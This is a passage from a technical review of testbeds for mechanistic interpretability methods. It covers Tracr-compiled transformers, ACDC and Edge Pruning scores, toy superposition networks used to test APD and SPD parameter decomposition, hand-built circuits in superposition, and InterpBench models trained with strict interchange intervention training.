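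*D*(network, circuit without the edge) − *D*(network, circuit) < *τ*

For language models, *D* is usually the KL divergence, which measures how much two sets of output probabilities differ. Conmy and colleagues used the squared distance between the outputs for compiled models.

In frac_prevs, ACDC would begin with the edges into the output. It removes the edges from the idle layers, because cutting them changes nothing, and keeps the edge from the attention head. It then tests the edges into that head. It keeps the edge from the MLP, which carries is_x. The edge from the input carries the positions that the head needs for its attention pattern, and whether ACDC keeps it depends on the ablation. Replacing its contents with zeros destroys the attention pattern, so ACDC keeps the edge. If the replacement comes from another input, ACDC removes the edge, because the positions are still 0, 1, 2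 and so on and the output doesn't change.

### Scores on two compiled programs

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on frac_prevs, which they call xproportion, and on a program that reverses a list. The answer keys contain 10 and 15 edges. They compared ACDC with subnetwork probing and with head importance scoring, which ranks components using gradients. The table gives the AUROC for finding the correct edges.

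| Method | Fraction of x, zero ablation | Fraction of x, corrupted inputs | Reversal, zero ablation | Reversal, corrupted inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 1.000 | 0.679 | 1.000 | 0.200 |
| Subnetwork probing | 0.829 | 0.525 | 0.801 | 0.193 |
| Head importance scoring | 0.679 | 0.679 | 0.577 | 0.577 |

ACDC was perfect with zero ablation, but on list reversal with corrupted inputs it did much worse than guessing. (In the paper's text, ACDC beats both other methods on that test, which contradicts these figures.) Part of ACDC's lead came from scoring edges, because the other two methods choose components. When Conmy and colleagues scored components instead, subnetwork probing was also perfect on both programs with zero ablation.

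On GPT-2 Small, an ordinary trained language model, the choice of ablation had the opposite effect. In one task, the model must complete a sentence with the right person's name. ACDC's results were scored against a circuit that other researchers had worked out by hand, and it scored 0.539 with zero ablation and 0.869 with corrupted inputs. Someone who chose the type of ablation based on the compiled models would have picked the worse one for GPT-2.

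Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, traced the low scores on compiled models to the answer key. The key for frac_prevs includes the edge that carries positions from the input to the head, which is correct under zero ablation. With corrupted inputs the edge makes no difference, so a method that leaves it out is marked wrong for doing its job properly. Miller and colleagues made a new key for corrupted inputs and adapted the other two methods to work on edges. All three methods then recovered both circuits perfectly. (Conmy and colleagues say that they had scrambled the position information in their corrupted inputs to deal with this problem, so the explanation may be incomplete.)

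Even a compiled network has no single correct circuit until someone decides what counts as removing an edge. Miller and colleagues say this choice depends on whether working out the positions is part of the task. The compiler does not specify that, although it determines what the network computes.

In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) also recovered both compiled circuits exactly, using zero ablation. Their method, Edge Pruning, gives each edge a number between 0 and 1, where 1 passes on the normal activation and 0 passes on the replacement. Gradient descent adjusts all these numbers together to match the full network's output with as few edges as possible, and a final step rounds them to 0 or 1. They chose different settings for the two programs, and at first struggled to set the pressure towards fewer edges for list reversal. They could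 tune the method because they knew what the circuits should look like, which nobody knows for an ordinary model.

### What a perfect score can show

Edge Pruning and ACDC both get full marks on the compiled programs, so this test cannot rank them, but they differ widely on GPT-2. Bhaskar and colleagues compared the two methods' circuits for a varied version of the name task, after removing 96.6 per cent of the edges. The KL divergence from the full model was 0.25 for Edge Pruning and 0.92 for ACDC, where lower is better.

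The tie also hides any advantage the testbed gives localist methods. If a localist method and a rival both score 1, the testbed may suit the localist method far better, or it may just be easy. A perfect score does rule out problems such as a serious bug or an inability to find even a very tidy circuit. A failure would also be informative, provided the answer key matched the ablation.

Compiled weights remove one of the hardest decisions in circuit discovery, the choice of threshold. Conmy and colleagues found that, with zero ablation, ACDC recovered a compiled circuit at any threshold above zero. This makes sense if irrelevant edges contribute exactly nothing, since even a tiny threshold then separates them from the rest. In GPT-2, the results depend heavily on the threshold. With a strict threshold, ACDC returned nine attention heads for the name task, all of them in the published circuit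 but fewer than half of its 26. With a much looser one, it found more of the known heads, along with many that the published circuit doesn't include.

They also ran ACDC on frac_prevs at a finer scale, treating each neuron and each residual stream dimension as a separate unit. ACDC kept only the neurons and dimensions that the program uses. This version depends on the variables lying on coordinate axes, so a rotation would make it fail, although the edge-level version would be unaffected.

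A small experiment in the same paper shows what the two compiled programs leave out. Conmy and colleagues built a one-layer transformer by hand in which two attention heads each output 1, and an MLP computes

1 − ReLU(1 − *x* − *y*)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is 1 if either head is active, so the heads are redundant copies like those in the earlier example. ACDC found one head and missed the other. Subnetwork probing also found only one, and added several parts that do not belong. Head importance scoring found neither. The same algorithm that was perfect on Tracr's circuits thus failed on a circuit with three working parts. Hand-built networks don't have to be free of redundancy. Tracr's are, because its compiler translates each operation once.

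Redundancy may also explain a result on GPT-2. Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning from 12 random starting points on each of three tasks. The circuits were about equally faithful, but two circuits for the same task typically shared only 50 to 70 per cent of their combined edges. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that some components are vital while others are redundant. A compiled model's answer key has only one circuit, so it cannot show whether a method would find alternatives.

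### Sparse autoencoders on compiled models

*Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) describes a method that trains an SAE on the outputs of attention heads, then decides whether each head belongs to the circuit based on how many different learned features it activates. This method also reached the maximum AUROC of 1.0 on all four compiled programs: list reversal, frac_prevs, sorting, and sorting by frequency.

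This is weak evidence that compiled models are fair to methods that can handle distributed representations. The test used an SAE to find which components, in this case parts of attention heads, write anything significant to the residual stream. It did not check whether the learned features matched the program's variables. A compiled model also performs only one task, so the test had no contrasting inputs on which the circuit would be inactive, and the method only had to distinguish working heads from idle ones.

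Lindner and colleagues proposed Tracr for testing probes and other methods that locate variables, but researchers have mainly used it to test circuit discovery. Tests of DAS on compiled models seem rare, if any exist. Testing DAS on unrotated models would reveal little, because it could do no better there than a method that swaps single dimensions.

### A minimum bar

Lindner and colleagues anticipated much of this, warning that compiled models will always be simpler than real ones and will tend to fit researchers' existing ideas about transformers. They single out the axis-aligned, orthogonal residual stream and say evaluators should make sure tools do not exploit it. They call success on a compiled model "a minimum bar rather than a full validation".

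Lindner and colleagues list other limits too. RASP programs produce definite answers, whereas parts of a language model often raise or lower the probability of a word. RASP's attention patterns are all-or-nothing. Tracr reserves space for each variable in every layer, even layers that don't use it, while real models probably reuse dimensions. They see compression, which squeezes the variables into fewer dimensions, as a more thorough remedy than rotation. InterpBench instead trains networks to follow a known circuit.

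The decompiler in Thurnherr and Riesen's *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024) probably does depend on the tidiness of compiled weights. They generated about 533,000 random RASP programs, compiled them, and trained a transformer to recover the code from the raw weight matrices. On 1,000 new programs, 73 per cent of its answers computed the same function as the original and 26 per cent were identical to it. Thurnherr and Riesen note that Tracr's weights are very sparse, while trained weights are dense and unstructured. Even a rotation would replace many of the zeros with other numbers without changing the program, and a decompiler that wasn't trained on such weights would probably perform poorly.

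Two programs are also a narrow basis for judging a method. *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) contains 121 programs and their compiled transformers. GPT-4 wrote 49 of the programs correctly, and people wrote the rest. Most contain 3 to 10 RASP functions, though the longest has 43. The largest network has 2.7 million parameters. The tasks vary, but the structure of the networks does not, because the same compiler made them all.

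Thurnherr and Scheurer argue that compiled models are suitable for testing methods but not for developing them, because a method that can interpret Tracr's weights may fail on trained ones, while a method that works on trained transformers should also work on Tracr's. The second claim is questionable, since some methods might rely on features of real models that compiled ones lack, as Lindner and colleagues point out. SAEs are a plausible example, because a network that runs three lines of code has few variables to find. The same problem kept SAEs out of the InterpBench comparison. Such methods may fail on compiled models and still work on trained ones, so a poor score would be weak evidence against them.

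### Compilers and compiled models since Tracr

ALTA, a compiler released in 2024, extends the approach to programs with loops. It can produce Universal Transformers, which apply the same layer repeatedly. One component may then be used in many steps of a program, so ALTA relaxes Tracr's rule of one component per operation.

Some recent papers keep Tracr's programs but change the networks. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) compiles RASP programs and converts the compiled models into transformers whose weights are distributed like those of trained models. This removes some of the sparsity that a method could exploit. *Tracr-Injection* (2025) trains a pretrained language model, layer by layer, to reproduce a compiled model's representations, which places a known algorithm inside a network that has learned many other things.

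*Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) uses Tracr to compile two programs into transformers that behave identically, then tests whether a method can distinguish their mechanisms. Both programs detect an "a" followed immediately by a "b". One uses a single joint rule for the pair, while the other checks the previous symbol for "a" and the current symbol for "b" separately, then combines the results. The two networks' outputs matched at all 98 positions across all 30 sequences of up to four symbols, so a method can tell them apart only by detecting how each network divides the computation.

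## Small networks in which features are made to overlap

Rotating a compiled transformer's residual stream hides its variables from neuron-level methods, but each variable still has its own direction, at right angles to the others. The compiler's designers also compressed the variables into fewer dimensions, so that some directions had to overlap, to test whether a known mechanism survives superposition.

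### Compressing a compiled transformer

Lindner and colleagues started with a compiled model whose residual stream had *D* dimensions and added one matrix, *W*, which projects *D* numbers down to a smaller number *d*. Whatever a component writes passes through *W*, and whatever it reads passes back through the transpose of *W*. They froze all the other weights and trained only *W*, using a loss with two equally weighted terms:

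loss = (error in the final output) + (sum over layers of the squared difference between the two models' layer outputs)

The first term measures whether the compressed model gets the right answers. The second penalises it for reaching them through different intermediate values.

The program frac_prevs, which computes the fraction of symbols so far that are "x", needed only 6 of its 14 dimensions to perform essentially as well as before. In the 8-dimensional version that Lindner and colleagues examined, *W* kept mostly separate dimensions for the input "x", the variable is_x and the answer. It discarded the symbols "a", "b" and "c", which the program doesn't need, and gave the position variables overlapping directions. This matches what Elhage and colleagues saw in their toy networks, where rarely active features shared dimensions. The directions for "x" and is_x also partly overlapped, probably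 because the two carry almost the same information.

The other program they compressed sorts a list of distinct numbers by working out each number's target position and then moving it there. The compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the compiled model, where 1 would mean the outputs pointed in the same direction. Lindner and colleagues attributed the difference to how the two models store the target position. The compiled model uses a categorical variable, so the third of four positions is 0, 0, 1, 0, while the compressed model seems to use a single number.

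The written program is therefore no longer an exact answer key, even though the loss penalised departures from it. The attention heads and MLPs keep their frozen weights and their places in the network, so an answer key that lists components probably still holds. But the program may no longer show accurately how the network represents its variables, which is what a direction-finding method is supposed to discover. Lindner and colleagues could have trained more of the weights to get a more realistic network, but they note that it would then have matched the program even less closely.

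### Splitting weights into mechanisms

Other researchers have trained small networks from scratch on tasks chosen to force features to overlap, and have used them mainly to test parameter decomposition. Braun and colleagues called the original version of this method attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). Each piece in APD is the size of the whole network. The method has one loss for each of the aims described earlier: the pieces should sum to the original weights, each input should need only a few of them, and each piece should be simple. To limit how many pieces each input needs, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each piece contributes to the output, keeps only the top few, and trains their sum to give the same output as the full network. To keep the pieces simple, it penalises those that span many layers or have high rank. A rank-one matrix, the simplest kind, reads from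 one direction and writes to one direction.

Braun and colleagues first tested APD on Elhage and colleagues' network, which stores five features in two dimensions. Its weight matrix has one column per feature, and when only one feature is active, the network needs only that column. Braun and colleagues therefore took the five columns as the true mechanisms. Standard matrix factorizations can't recover them, because the matrix has rank two and those methods return at most two pieces. APD found all five, but its versions of the columns were about a tenth too short.

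APD has practical problems. It needs a lot of memory, gradients can be poor estimates of what removing a piece would do, and the user must say in advance how many pieces an input should need. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced it with a method called SPD, which splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces:

*W* ≈ *U*₁*V*₁ᵀ + *U*₂*V*₂ᵀ + …

There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. For each piece and each input, a small auxiliary network predicts a causal importance *g* between 0 and 1. SPD then multiplies each piece by a random number between its *g* and 1, and trains the resulting network to match the original network's output. A piece with *g* = 1 stays intact, while one with *g* = 0 may shrink by any amount. Another loss pushes every *g* towards 0, so a piece keeps a high *g* only if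 shrinking it would change the output.

| Test network | APD | SPD |
|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | Direction match 0.998, length ratio 0.893 | 1.000 and 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996 and 0.935 | 1.000 and 1.010 |
| Either of these with an identity matrix added | Failed | 1.000, with length ratios of 0.992 and 1.031 |
| 100 functions on 50 neurons, one layer | One piece per function, some mixed | One input piece per function |
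| The same, over two layers | As above, with more mixed pieces | As above, with contributions slightly too large |
| 102 functions on 51 neurons, three layers | Too sensitive to settings | One group of input pieces per function |

(A direction match of 1 means that every true column has a piece pointing the same way, and a length ratio of 1 means that the lengths agree too.)

The added identity matrix passes on the two hidden numbers unchanged, so every input uses all of it. Some activation-based methods would keep dividing such a layer into finer features as their dictionaries grew. In the smaller network, SPD split the matrix into two rank-one pieces, the fewest that can add up to it.

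### A hundred functions on fifty neurons

Storing overlapping features is easier than computing with them, so Braun and colleagues also designed a network with more functions to compute than neurons. It takes 100 inputs, of which only a few are active at a time. A fixed random embedding gives each input its own direction in a residual stream of 1,000 dimensions. A single MLP with 50 neurons reads from the stream and adds its result back, and the transpose of the embedding turns the stream into 100 outputs. The target for each output is

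*y*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ + ReLU(*x*ᵢ)

The residual connection supplies the *x*ᵢ term, which leaves the MLP to compute 100 ReLU functions. The obvious strategy is to give 50 of them a neuron each and ignore the rest. An ignored function has an average squared error of 1/6 when its input is active, since the input is spread evenly between −1 and 1, so the average over all 100 is 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network did better and used several neurons for each function. Braun and colleagues called this "compressed computation" rather than "computation in superposition" because they suspected that the solution depended less on sparse inputs than superposition should, but they could not settle the question.

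APD found a piece for each of the 100 functions. To check them, Braun and colleagues removed half the pieces at a time. The output barely changed when they kept the pieces for the active inputs, but otherwise the error was large. Some pieces also partly computed a second function.

SPD agreed with APD about the MLP's input weights but not its output weights. APD had split the output weights into 100 pieces, roughly one per function, whereas SPD found 50 pieces that were all active together, which amounts to one indivisible mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues say they had been unsure which answer was right. They decided that SPD's was and attributed APD's to a poor choice for the number of active pieces, so part of the ground truth came from the method being tested.

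### What the network was really computing

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found a flaw in the toy itself. A hundred random directions in 1,000 dimensions are only nearly at right angles, so the residual connection doesn't return each input cleanly. A little of every input leaks into every other output. The MLP has to correct the leaks as well as compute the ReLUs, which makes its real target

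ReLU(*x*) + *Mx*

where *M* is the identity matrix minus the table of overlaps between the embedding directions. The overlaps are typically about 1/√1000, or 0.03.

Bhagat and colleagues reproduced the original results by training a plain one-layer network on this target, which let them vary *M* on its own. With *M* set to zero, the network no longer beat the obvious strategy on sparse inputs. A network trained with leaks also lost its advantage immediately when training continued without them, so the leaks had done more than help it find a good solution. With random leaks, the loss fell as their typical size rose to about 0.03, then rose again. The neurons mostly read and wrote within the 50 directions that matter most in *M* and largely ignored the other 50.

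This is good evidence that the advantage came from the leaks and not from computing 100 clean functions, but it doesn't fully explain the network. Bhagat and colleagues built weights by hand from a factorization of *M*. These weights beat the obvious strategy but did not match the trained loss. They also did not work out how well that strategy could do if it adapted to the leaks. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, add that the curves come from single runs without error bars.

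The developers of parameter decomposition do not seem to have contested the criticism. Bushnaq and colleagues refer readers to an early version of it in their account of SPD, and Stefan Heimersheim is an author of both the original toy model and the critique. The critique undermines the assumption that the true mechanisms were 100 separate ReLU functions, which was the reason for counting 100 pieces as a success. It doesn't prove either decomposition wrong, since the network has weights that can be split.

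The most direct response was to repair the toy model. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection and trained on the fourth power of the error instead of the square. Suppose a network can either compute one function perfectly and miss another by 1, or miss both by 0.8. The average squared error is 0.5 in the first case and 0.64 in the second, so squared error favours dropping a function. The average fourth power is 0.5 in the first case and 0.41 in the second, so the new loss favours computing both imperfectly.

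Accordingly, the network trained with squared error computed half the functions and dropped the rest, while those trained with each higher power tried computed all 100 about equally well. In the fourth-power network, each function has a "codeword" of 5 to 7 neurons that switch on for it, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested the codewords by taking the activations that one input produced and placing them on another input's codeword neurons. In every case, the strongest output was the second input's.

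They then replaced the trained weights with a pattern defined by only the list of codewords and three numbers. The loss was 1.13 times that of the trained network, compared with about 28 times for the obvious strategy. A list of codewords they designed themselves did just as well. A person could therefore have written most of this network by hand, although it came from training.

It is also a clear case where neuron-level methods fail. Removing one neuron would weaken 10 to 12 unrelated functions by roughly a fifth each, without stopping any of them.

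### Mechanisms that span layers

Braun and colleagues also split the 50 neurons between two MLPs, so that the network computed each function partly in one layer and partly in the next. This breaks the assumption that each operation happens in one component. A search over components would correctly identify both MLPs as important for all 100 functions, but it would not reveal how the functions differ.

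APD found components that spanned both layers, though more of them mixed two functions than in the one-layer case. SPD handled three layers, which APD could not, but its results varied with the random seed.

SPD's success here also depends on knowing the network's mechanisms in advance. Each of its pieces lies in a single weight matrix, so a mechanism that spans three layers is split into at least three pieces, which someone has to group. Bushnaq and colleagues could group them easily because they knew which function each piece should serve, but they acknowledge that other networks would need a clustering algorithm. They also note that the losses in both methods favour mechanisms confined to one layer, so even a method designed for distributed computation can have a mild localist bias.

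The multi-layer networks have the same leaky residual connection as the original toy model, so the objection to that model probably applies to them too, although Bhagat and colleagues tested only one layer.

### Circuits written by hand into shared neurons

Unlike Tracr's compiler, people can also write networks whose variables share neurons. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, designed networks that compute many logical operations on shared neurons. One of their designs computes "both are true" for every pair of inputs. As Shi and colleagues explain it, each neuron connects to a random subset of the inputs, adds them up, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU. A neuron connected to inputs 3, 8 and 20 computes

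ReLU(*x*₃ + *x*₈ + *x*₂₀ − 1)

and switches on when at least two of them are true. To find out whether 3 and 8 are both true, one averages all the neurons connected to both. This particular neuron gives a false alarm when 8 and 20 are true and 3 is not, but few of the other neurons in the average also connect to 20. No single neuron computes the answer for any pair.

The proof applies to very large networks, because the required width grows with the eighth power of the logarithm of the number of inputs. For a million inputs, that is about 25 billion, ignoring constant factors. Shi and colleagues also describe a problem with using such networks as testbeds. A linear map can already read every pair's answer from suitable random one-layer networks, so a probe can succeed on a network that nobody designed or trained for the task.

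Bushnaq and Mendel (2024), in *Circuits in Superposition*, extended the idea from logical operations to whole small networks, many of which they packed into one larger network. Some of their mathematics was wrong, because errors would have grown too fast from layer to layer. A follow-up post, *Circuits in Superposition 2*, gives a corrected design. Each neuron of a small circuit gets copies on several neurons of the large network, and neurons from different circuits never share more than one of these. Averaging the copies recovers the original value, while interference from any one other circuit is diluted. If each circuit is *d* neurons wide, the large network is *D* neurons wide and *z* circuits are active at once, the number of circuits that fit is at most about

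*D*² / (*z*²*d*²)

ignoring logarithms. The number of features that the same layer could merely store grows exponentially with *D*. Adler and Shavit, in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved a limit of a similar kind: for a broad class of problems, computing *m* features takes at least on the order of √(*m* log *m*) neurons.

*Rotations in Superposition* describes a later, working example from the same research programme. The network packs 557 four-neuron circuits into layers of 1,000 neurons. Each circuit rotates a two-dimensional vector by its own angle at every layer if an "on" signal is present, and outputs zero otherwise. Every circuit neuron has six copies, so an average neuron in the large network serves about 13 circuit neurons (557 × 4 × 6 / 1,000). Setting one neuron in the large network to zero would remove at most a sixth of any circuit's variable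 while disturbing a dozen other circuits.

The network follows its design for only a few layers. With one circuit active, all 557 circuits beat a trivial guess for the first two rotations, and the average circuit did so for the first four of five. With three circuits active, at least one failed at the first rotation. The failures come from noise that switches on neurons belonging to inactive circuits, which creates more noise, a process the post calls a "seizure". As with Tracr's compression, overlap makes the answer key less reliable, here because the weights stop carrying out the intended computation even though they are exactly as designed.

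These constructions show that a network can be hand-written and still distributed, though they could depart further from localist assumptions. In the rotation network, each circuit occupies 24 identifiable neurons per layer, so a search that removed or restored groups of neurons might find it. Linda Linsefors, who worked on the corrected design, expects any network that computes in superposition over several layers to use a small share of its neurons for each circuit. Trained networks may be less sparse. *Compressed Computation: Dense Circuits in a Toy Model of the Universal-AND Problem* (2025) contrasts the mostly zero weights of hand-built designs with the dense circuits of a network trained on pairs of logical inputs.

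In the rotation work's corrected design, the largest source of error is noise carried over from earlier layers, which appears only from the second layer onwards. A network with one hidden layer, like Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's, never has to suppress this noise, so a method could succeed there without being able to recognise error suppression in a deeper network.

### When a method and its test share an author

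Braun and colleagues introduced APD, the compressed-computation network and the two-layer network in the same paper. This is not unusual. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar history for sparse autoencoders, which grew out of a hypothesis about features that researchers had checked in a toy network. But being introduced alongside these networks gives APD several advantages.

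The most serious source of bias is the choice of which mechanisms count as correct. Braun and colleagues justified treating the weight columns as the true mechanisms by noting that the columns add up to the weights, that each input needs few of them, and that each has rank one. APD's losses reward these same three properties. The choice is sensible, but a researcher who defined a mechanism differently might choose other mechanisms as correct and give APD a lower score. Knowledge of the toy model also helped in setting the number of active components for APD and in grouping SPD's subcomponents.

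Bushnaq and colleagues compare SPD with APD, but not with circuit search, DAS or SAEs. A search over heads and layers can find almost nothing in a network with one MLP, so these toy models exclude component-level methods, much as InterpBench's single-task models excluded SAEs. If these toy models favour any family of methods, it is parameter decomposition.

APD still failed on the identity-matrix and three-layer versions of the toy networks, as its developers reported. The repaired network should be a fairer test, because Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim worked out its codewords without using parameter decomposition. They plan to try APD and SPD on it. However, they don't fully understand the individual weights that make the trained network slightly better than their three-number version.

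The newest version of the method is applied to a language model, for which there is no known ground truth. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq and colleagues added the adversary because SPD's random shrinking can miss a rare but damaging combination. If shrinking 20 supposedly unneeded pieces does damage only when all of them fall below half strength, random sampling will find that combination about once in a million tries.

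With this stricter training, Bushnaq and colleagues found pieces of attention layers that typically ran across several heads. They got a better trade-off between accuracy and the number of active pieces than with transcoders, which imitate a layer using a large set of simple features. They also changed the model's predictions about emotions by editing weights by hand. These results suggest that the method is useful beyond its own toy networks, but they can't confirm that its pieces are the model's real mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues note that this would first require accepting that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks.

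Real models may also compute less in superposition than these toy networks. In *Rotations in Superposition*, Lucius Bushnaq describes very early results from decomposing models such as GPT-2 Small, where a layer rarely had more rank-one pieces than neurons. If these results hold up, a network that computes twice as many functions as it has neurons has more overlap than an ordinary network, while Tracr's networks have less.

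## Transformers trained to follow a given circuit

Tracr's weights look nothing like those of a trained network, and the small networks with overlapping features are mostly much simpler than transformers. Gupta and colleagues tried to get both a known circuit and realistic weights by training new transformers to follow the circuits of compiled programs. The resulting collection is called InterpBench.

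### Training on swapped activations

The training method builds on interchange intervention training (IIT), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021). They wanted to help networks generalize by putting known structure into them, not to make testbeds. In IIT, the researcher supplies an algorithm and assigns each of its variables to a part of the network. Training repeatedly performs the same interchange intervention on the algorithm and the network, and adjusts the weights until the outputs agree.

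Let *b* be a base input and *s* a source input. Write *A*(*b*; *V* ← *s*) for the algorithm's output on *b* when its variable *V* takes the value it has on *s*. Write *N*(*b*; *P* ← *s*) for the network's output on *b* when its part *P* takes the activation it has on *s*. If *P* is the part assigned to *V*, then

interchange loss = sum over pairs *b*, *s* of Loss(*A*(*b*; *V* ← *s*), *N*(*b*; *P* ← *s*))

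where Loss is any ordinary measure of error. If the total is zero, every such swap has the same effect in the network as in the algorithm.

An example from Geiger and colleagues shows that a network can give the right answers without having the right structure. It computes "*p* and *q*", with 1 for true and 0 for false. Its two hidden units hold 0.45*p* + 0.05*q* and 0.05*p* + 0.5*q*, and it answers "true" if their sum is more than 1. The network is correct on all four inputs. Suppose the first unit is meant to store *p* and the second *q*. When only *q* is true, the units hold 0.05 and 0.5. Replacing the first unit's value with 0.45, its value when only *p* is true, should make the answer "true", but the sum is 0.95. Six of the 32 possible swaps of a single unit's value give the wrong answer.

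One training step fixed all six. Afterwards the first unit's value was about 0.50*p* + 0.05*q*, so it still depended slightly on *q*. IIT controls how a part affects the output, but it does not require the part to store its variable without mixing in others.

### Why IIT needed a stricter version

IIT never intervenes on parts of the network that have no assigned variable, so those parts can affect the output without being detected. Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with a network of three nodes that should compute 3*x* + 2 using only one of them. For example, suppose the assigned node outputs 3*x*, the other two output *x* and 2 − *x*, and the network adds all three. The total is always 3*x* + 2. If *x* is 1 and the assigned node takes its value from an input of 5, the output is 15 + 1 + 1 = 17, as the algorithm requires. The network therefore passes every test in IIT. But if the node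 that outputs *x* takes its value from the input of 5 instead, the output is 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 when it should still be 5, so an answer key that listed only the assigned node would be wrong.

Strict interchange intervention training (SIIT) adds a loss for such cases. If *U* is an unassigned component and *y* is the correct answer for *b*, then

strictness loss = sum over pairs *b*, *s* of Loss(*y*, *N*(*b*; *U* ← *s*))

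This penalises the network whenever swapping an unassigned component's activation changes the answer. As in IIT, there is also a loss for ordinary performance without any swaps:

behaviour loss = sum over inputs *b* of Loss(*y*, *N*(*b*))

SIIT minimises all three. In the example, it would stop the two unassigned nodes from varying with *x*. It would still allow one of them to output 2 on every input, because swapping a constant for itself has no effect.

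Gupta and colleagues trained networks on 16 circuits with and without the strictness loss. Several unassigned components had large effects on the output in networks trained without it. When the loss was included, swapping a single unassigned component changed at most 9 per cent of a model's answers, and almost none in most models.

### The models in InterpBench

InterpBench contains 86 small transformers, of which 85 follow circuits from Tracr programs and one follows a simplified version of GPT-2 Small's published name-completion circuit. Gupta and colleagues used 16 of the Tracr-based models for their main evaluation and added the other 69 later. The 16 tasks in the main evaluation include frac_prevs, removing consecutive duplicates and detecting spam from keywords.

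A compiled transformer usually has only one or two attention heads per layer. The new models have up to four, so they include heads outside the circuit that a method should reject. Gupta and colleagues assigned each Tracr head to a random head in the same layer of the new model, and each MLP to that layer's MLP. They trained the 16 main models until two scores reached 100 per cent on validation data. The first score is the proportion of swaps of assigned components that gave the algorithm's output, and the second is the proportion of swaps of unassigned components that left the answer unchanged. Some of the later models score slightly lower, such as 99.6 per cent.

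The 86 models have far fewer than 86 distinct circuits. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, compared the circuits of 84 of the models. They set aside one whose released weights were defective and 48 that duplicated the circuits of eight others, leaving 35. Many of the programs apply one function to each number in a list, such as doubling, squaring or taking the cosine. A single MLP can do any of these, which probably explains most of the duplicates.

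SIIT also fails fairly often. Tan and colleagues used it on 30 more programs, and 21 of the resulting transformers did not reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs.

### How realistic the models are

Gupta and colleagues compared their models with transformers of the same size that had learned the same tasks by ordinary training. For the frac_prevs task, the KL divergence from the ordinary model's weight histogram was 6.87 for the compiled model and 0.16 for the SIIT model. But a histogram ignores how the weights are arranged, so shuffling all the weights in a matrix would destroy the computation and leave the histogram unchanged.

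Gupta and colleagues also compared the models' behaviour. They ran ACDC, which removes connections one by one if they hardly affect the output, at many thresholds. At each threshold, they replaced the parts ACDC rejected with their average activations and measured the model's accuracy. Across thresholds, the accuracy of SIIT models correlated at 0.80 with that of ordinary models, compared with 0.57 for compiled models. ACDC also tended to find the circuits of compiled models more easily. Models trained with plain IIT were slightly closer to ordinary networks on both measures (0.12 for the histogram and 0.86 for the correlation). The strictness loss may therefore make a network a little less natural, but Gupta and colleagues consider the differences too small to support a claim.

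They also tested the circuits with kinds of ablation not used in training. Replacing one unassigned component with its average activation had almost no effect, but replacing it with zeros sometimes had a large one. In a model that compares the numbers of open and closed brackets, zeroing the median unassigned component changed 75 per cent of the answers. This is probably partly because some components contribute a constant. If a node always outputs the 2 in 3*x* + 2, replacing it with its average changes nothing, but zeroing it makes every answer wrong. Most of the components that had large effects when zeroed did have nearly constant activations.

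Gupta and colleagues also replaced all the unassigned components with their averages at once. Nine of the 16 models then kept the right answer less than 90 per cent of the time, and the frac_prevs model almost never came within 0.05 of its usual output. If the unassigned components had been constant, nothing would have changed. Gupta and colleagues point out that replacing many activations at once can push a model outside its normal range. Small influences that are harmless one at a time may also have added up. Either way, the circuit in the answer key does not fully reproduce the model's behaviour on its own.

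Zero ablation can therefore make a wrong circuit look better than the right one. Geng and colleagues compared the known circuits of ten InterpBench models with altered versions of those circuits. In a model that swaps neighbouring elements of a list, altered circuits scored higher on faithfulness than the true circuit in 71.7 per cent of comparisons under zero ablation, but in only 1.1 per cent under resampling.

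### Learned weights in assigned places

Gradient descent sets the weights of these models, but the training losses largely determine where the computation happens. The interchange loss ties each step of the program to an assigned component, and the strictness loss penalises any other component that affects the answer. A network that spread a step over several heads, or kept a spare copy in an unassigned one, would usually have a higher loss. SIIT should therefore produce circuits about as localised as Tracr's at the level of components. This is an inference from the losses, since Gupta and colleagues did not set out to measure how distributed their models are.

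| Localist assumption | Compiled by Tracr | Trained with SIIT |
|---|---|---|
| One variable per neuron | True of the residual stream | Not required |
| One operation per component | Built in | Rewarded by the interchange loss |
| Single interventions show effects | Usually true | Rewarded by the interchange loss |
| One small circuit | Built in | Rewarded by the strictness loss |

Only the first assumption is clearly weaker. SIIT lets activations mix freely inside a head or an MLP, so a neuron-level method loses the advantage it had on Tracr's coordinate axes. A method that searches over components loses much less. The circuits are still harder to find than compiled ones, because the idle components no longer contribute exactly zero.

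Gupta and colleagues' results on the name-completion task support this. In their trained model, swapping the activation of the median circuit component changed the answer 99 per cent of the time, and swapping that of the least important one changed it 48 per cent of the time. In GPT-2 Small, swapping a component of the published circuit changed the answer only 2.8 per cent of the time on average, compared with 0.9 per cent for components outside the circuit. Some outside components mattered more than some inside ones. Gupta and colleagues suggest that GPT-2's circuit may be more spread out or more redundant.

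The comparison is not quite fair, because GPT-2 is much larger and its units here were mostly single heads. The InterpBench model has six layers, and each step of the circuit has its own layer. The model is a partial exception to the argument above, because a step could be spread over that layer's four heads without penalty.

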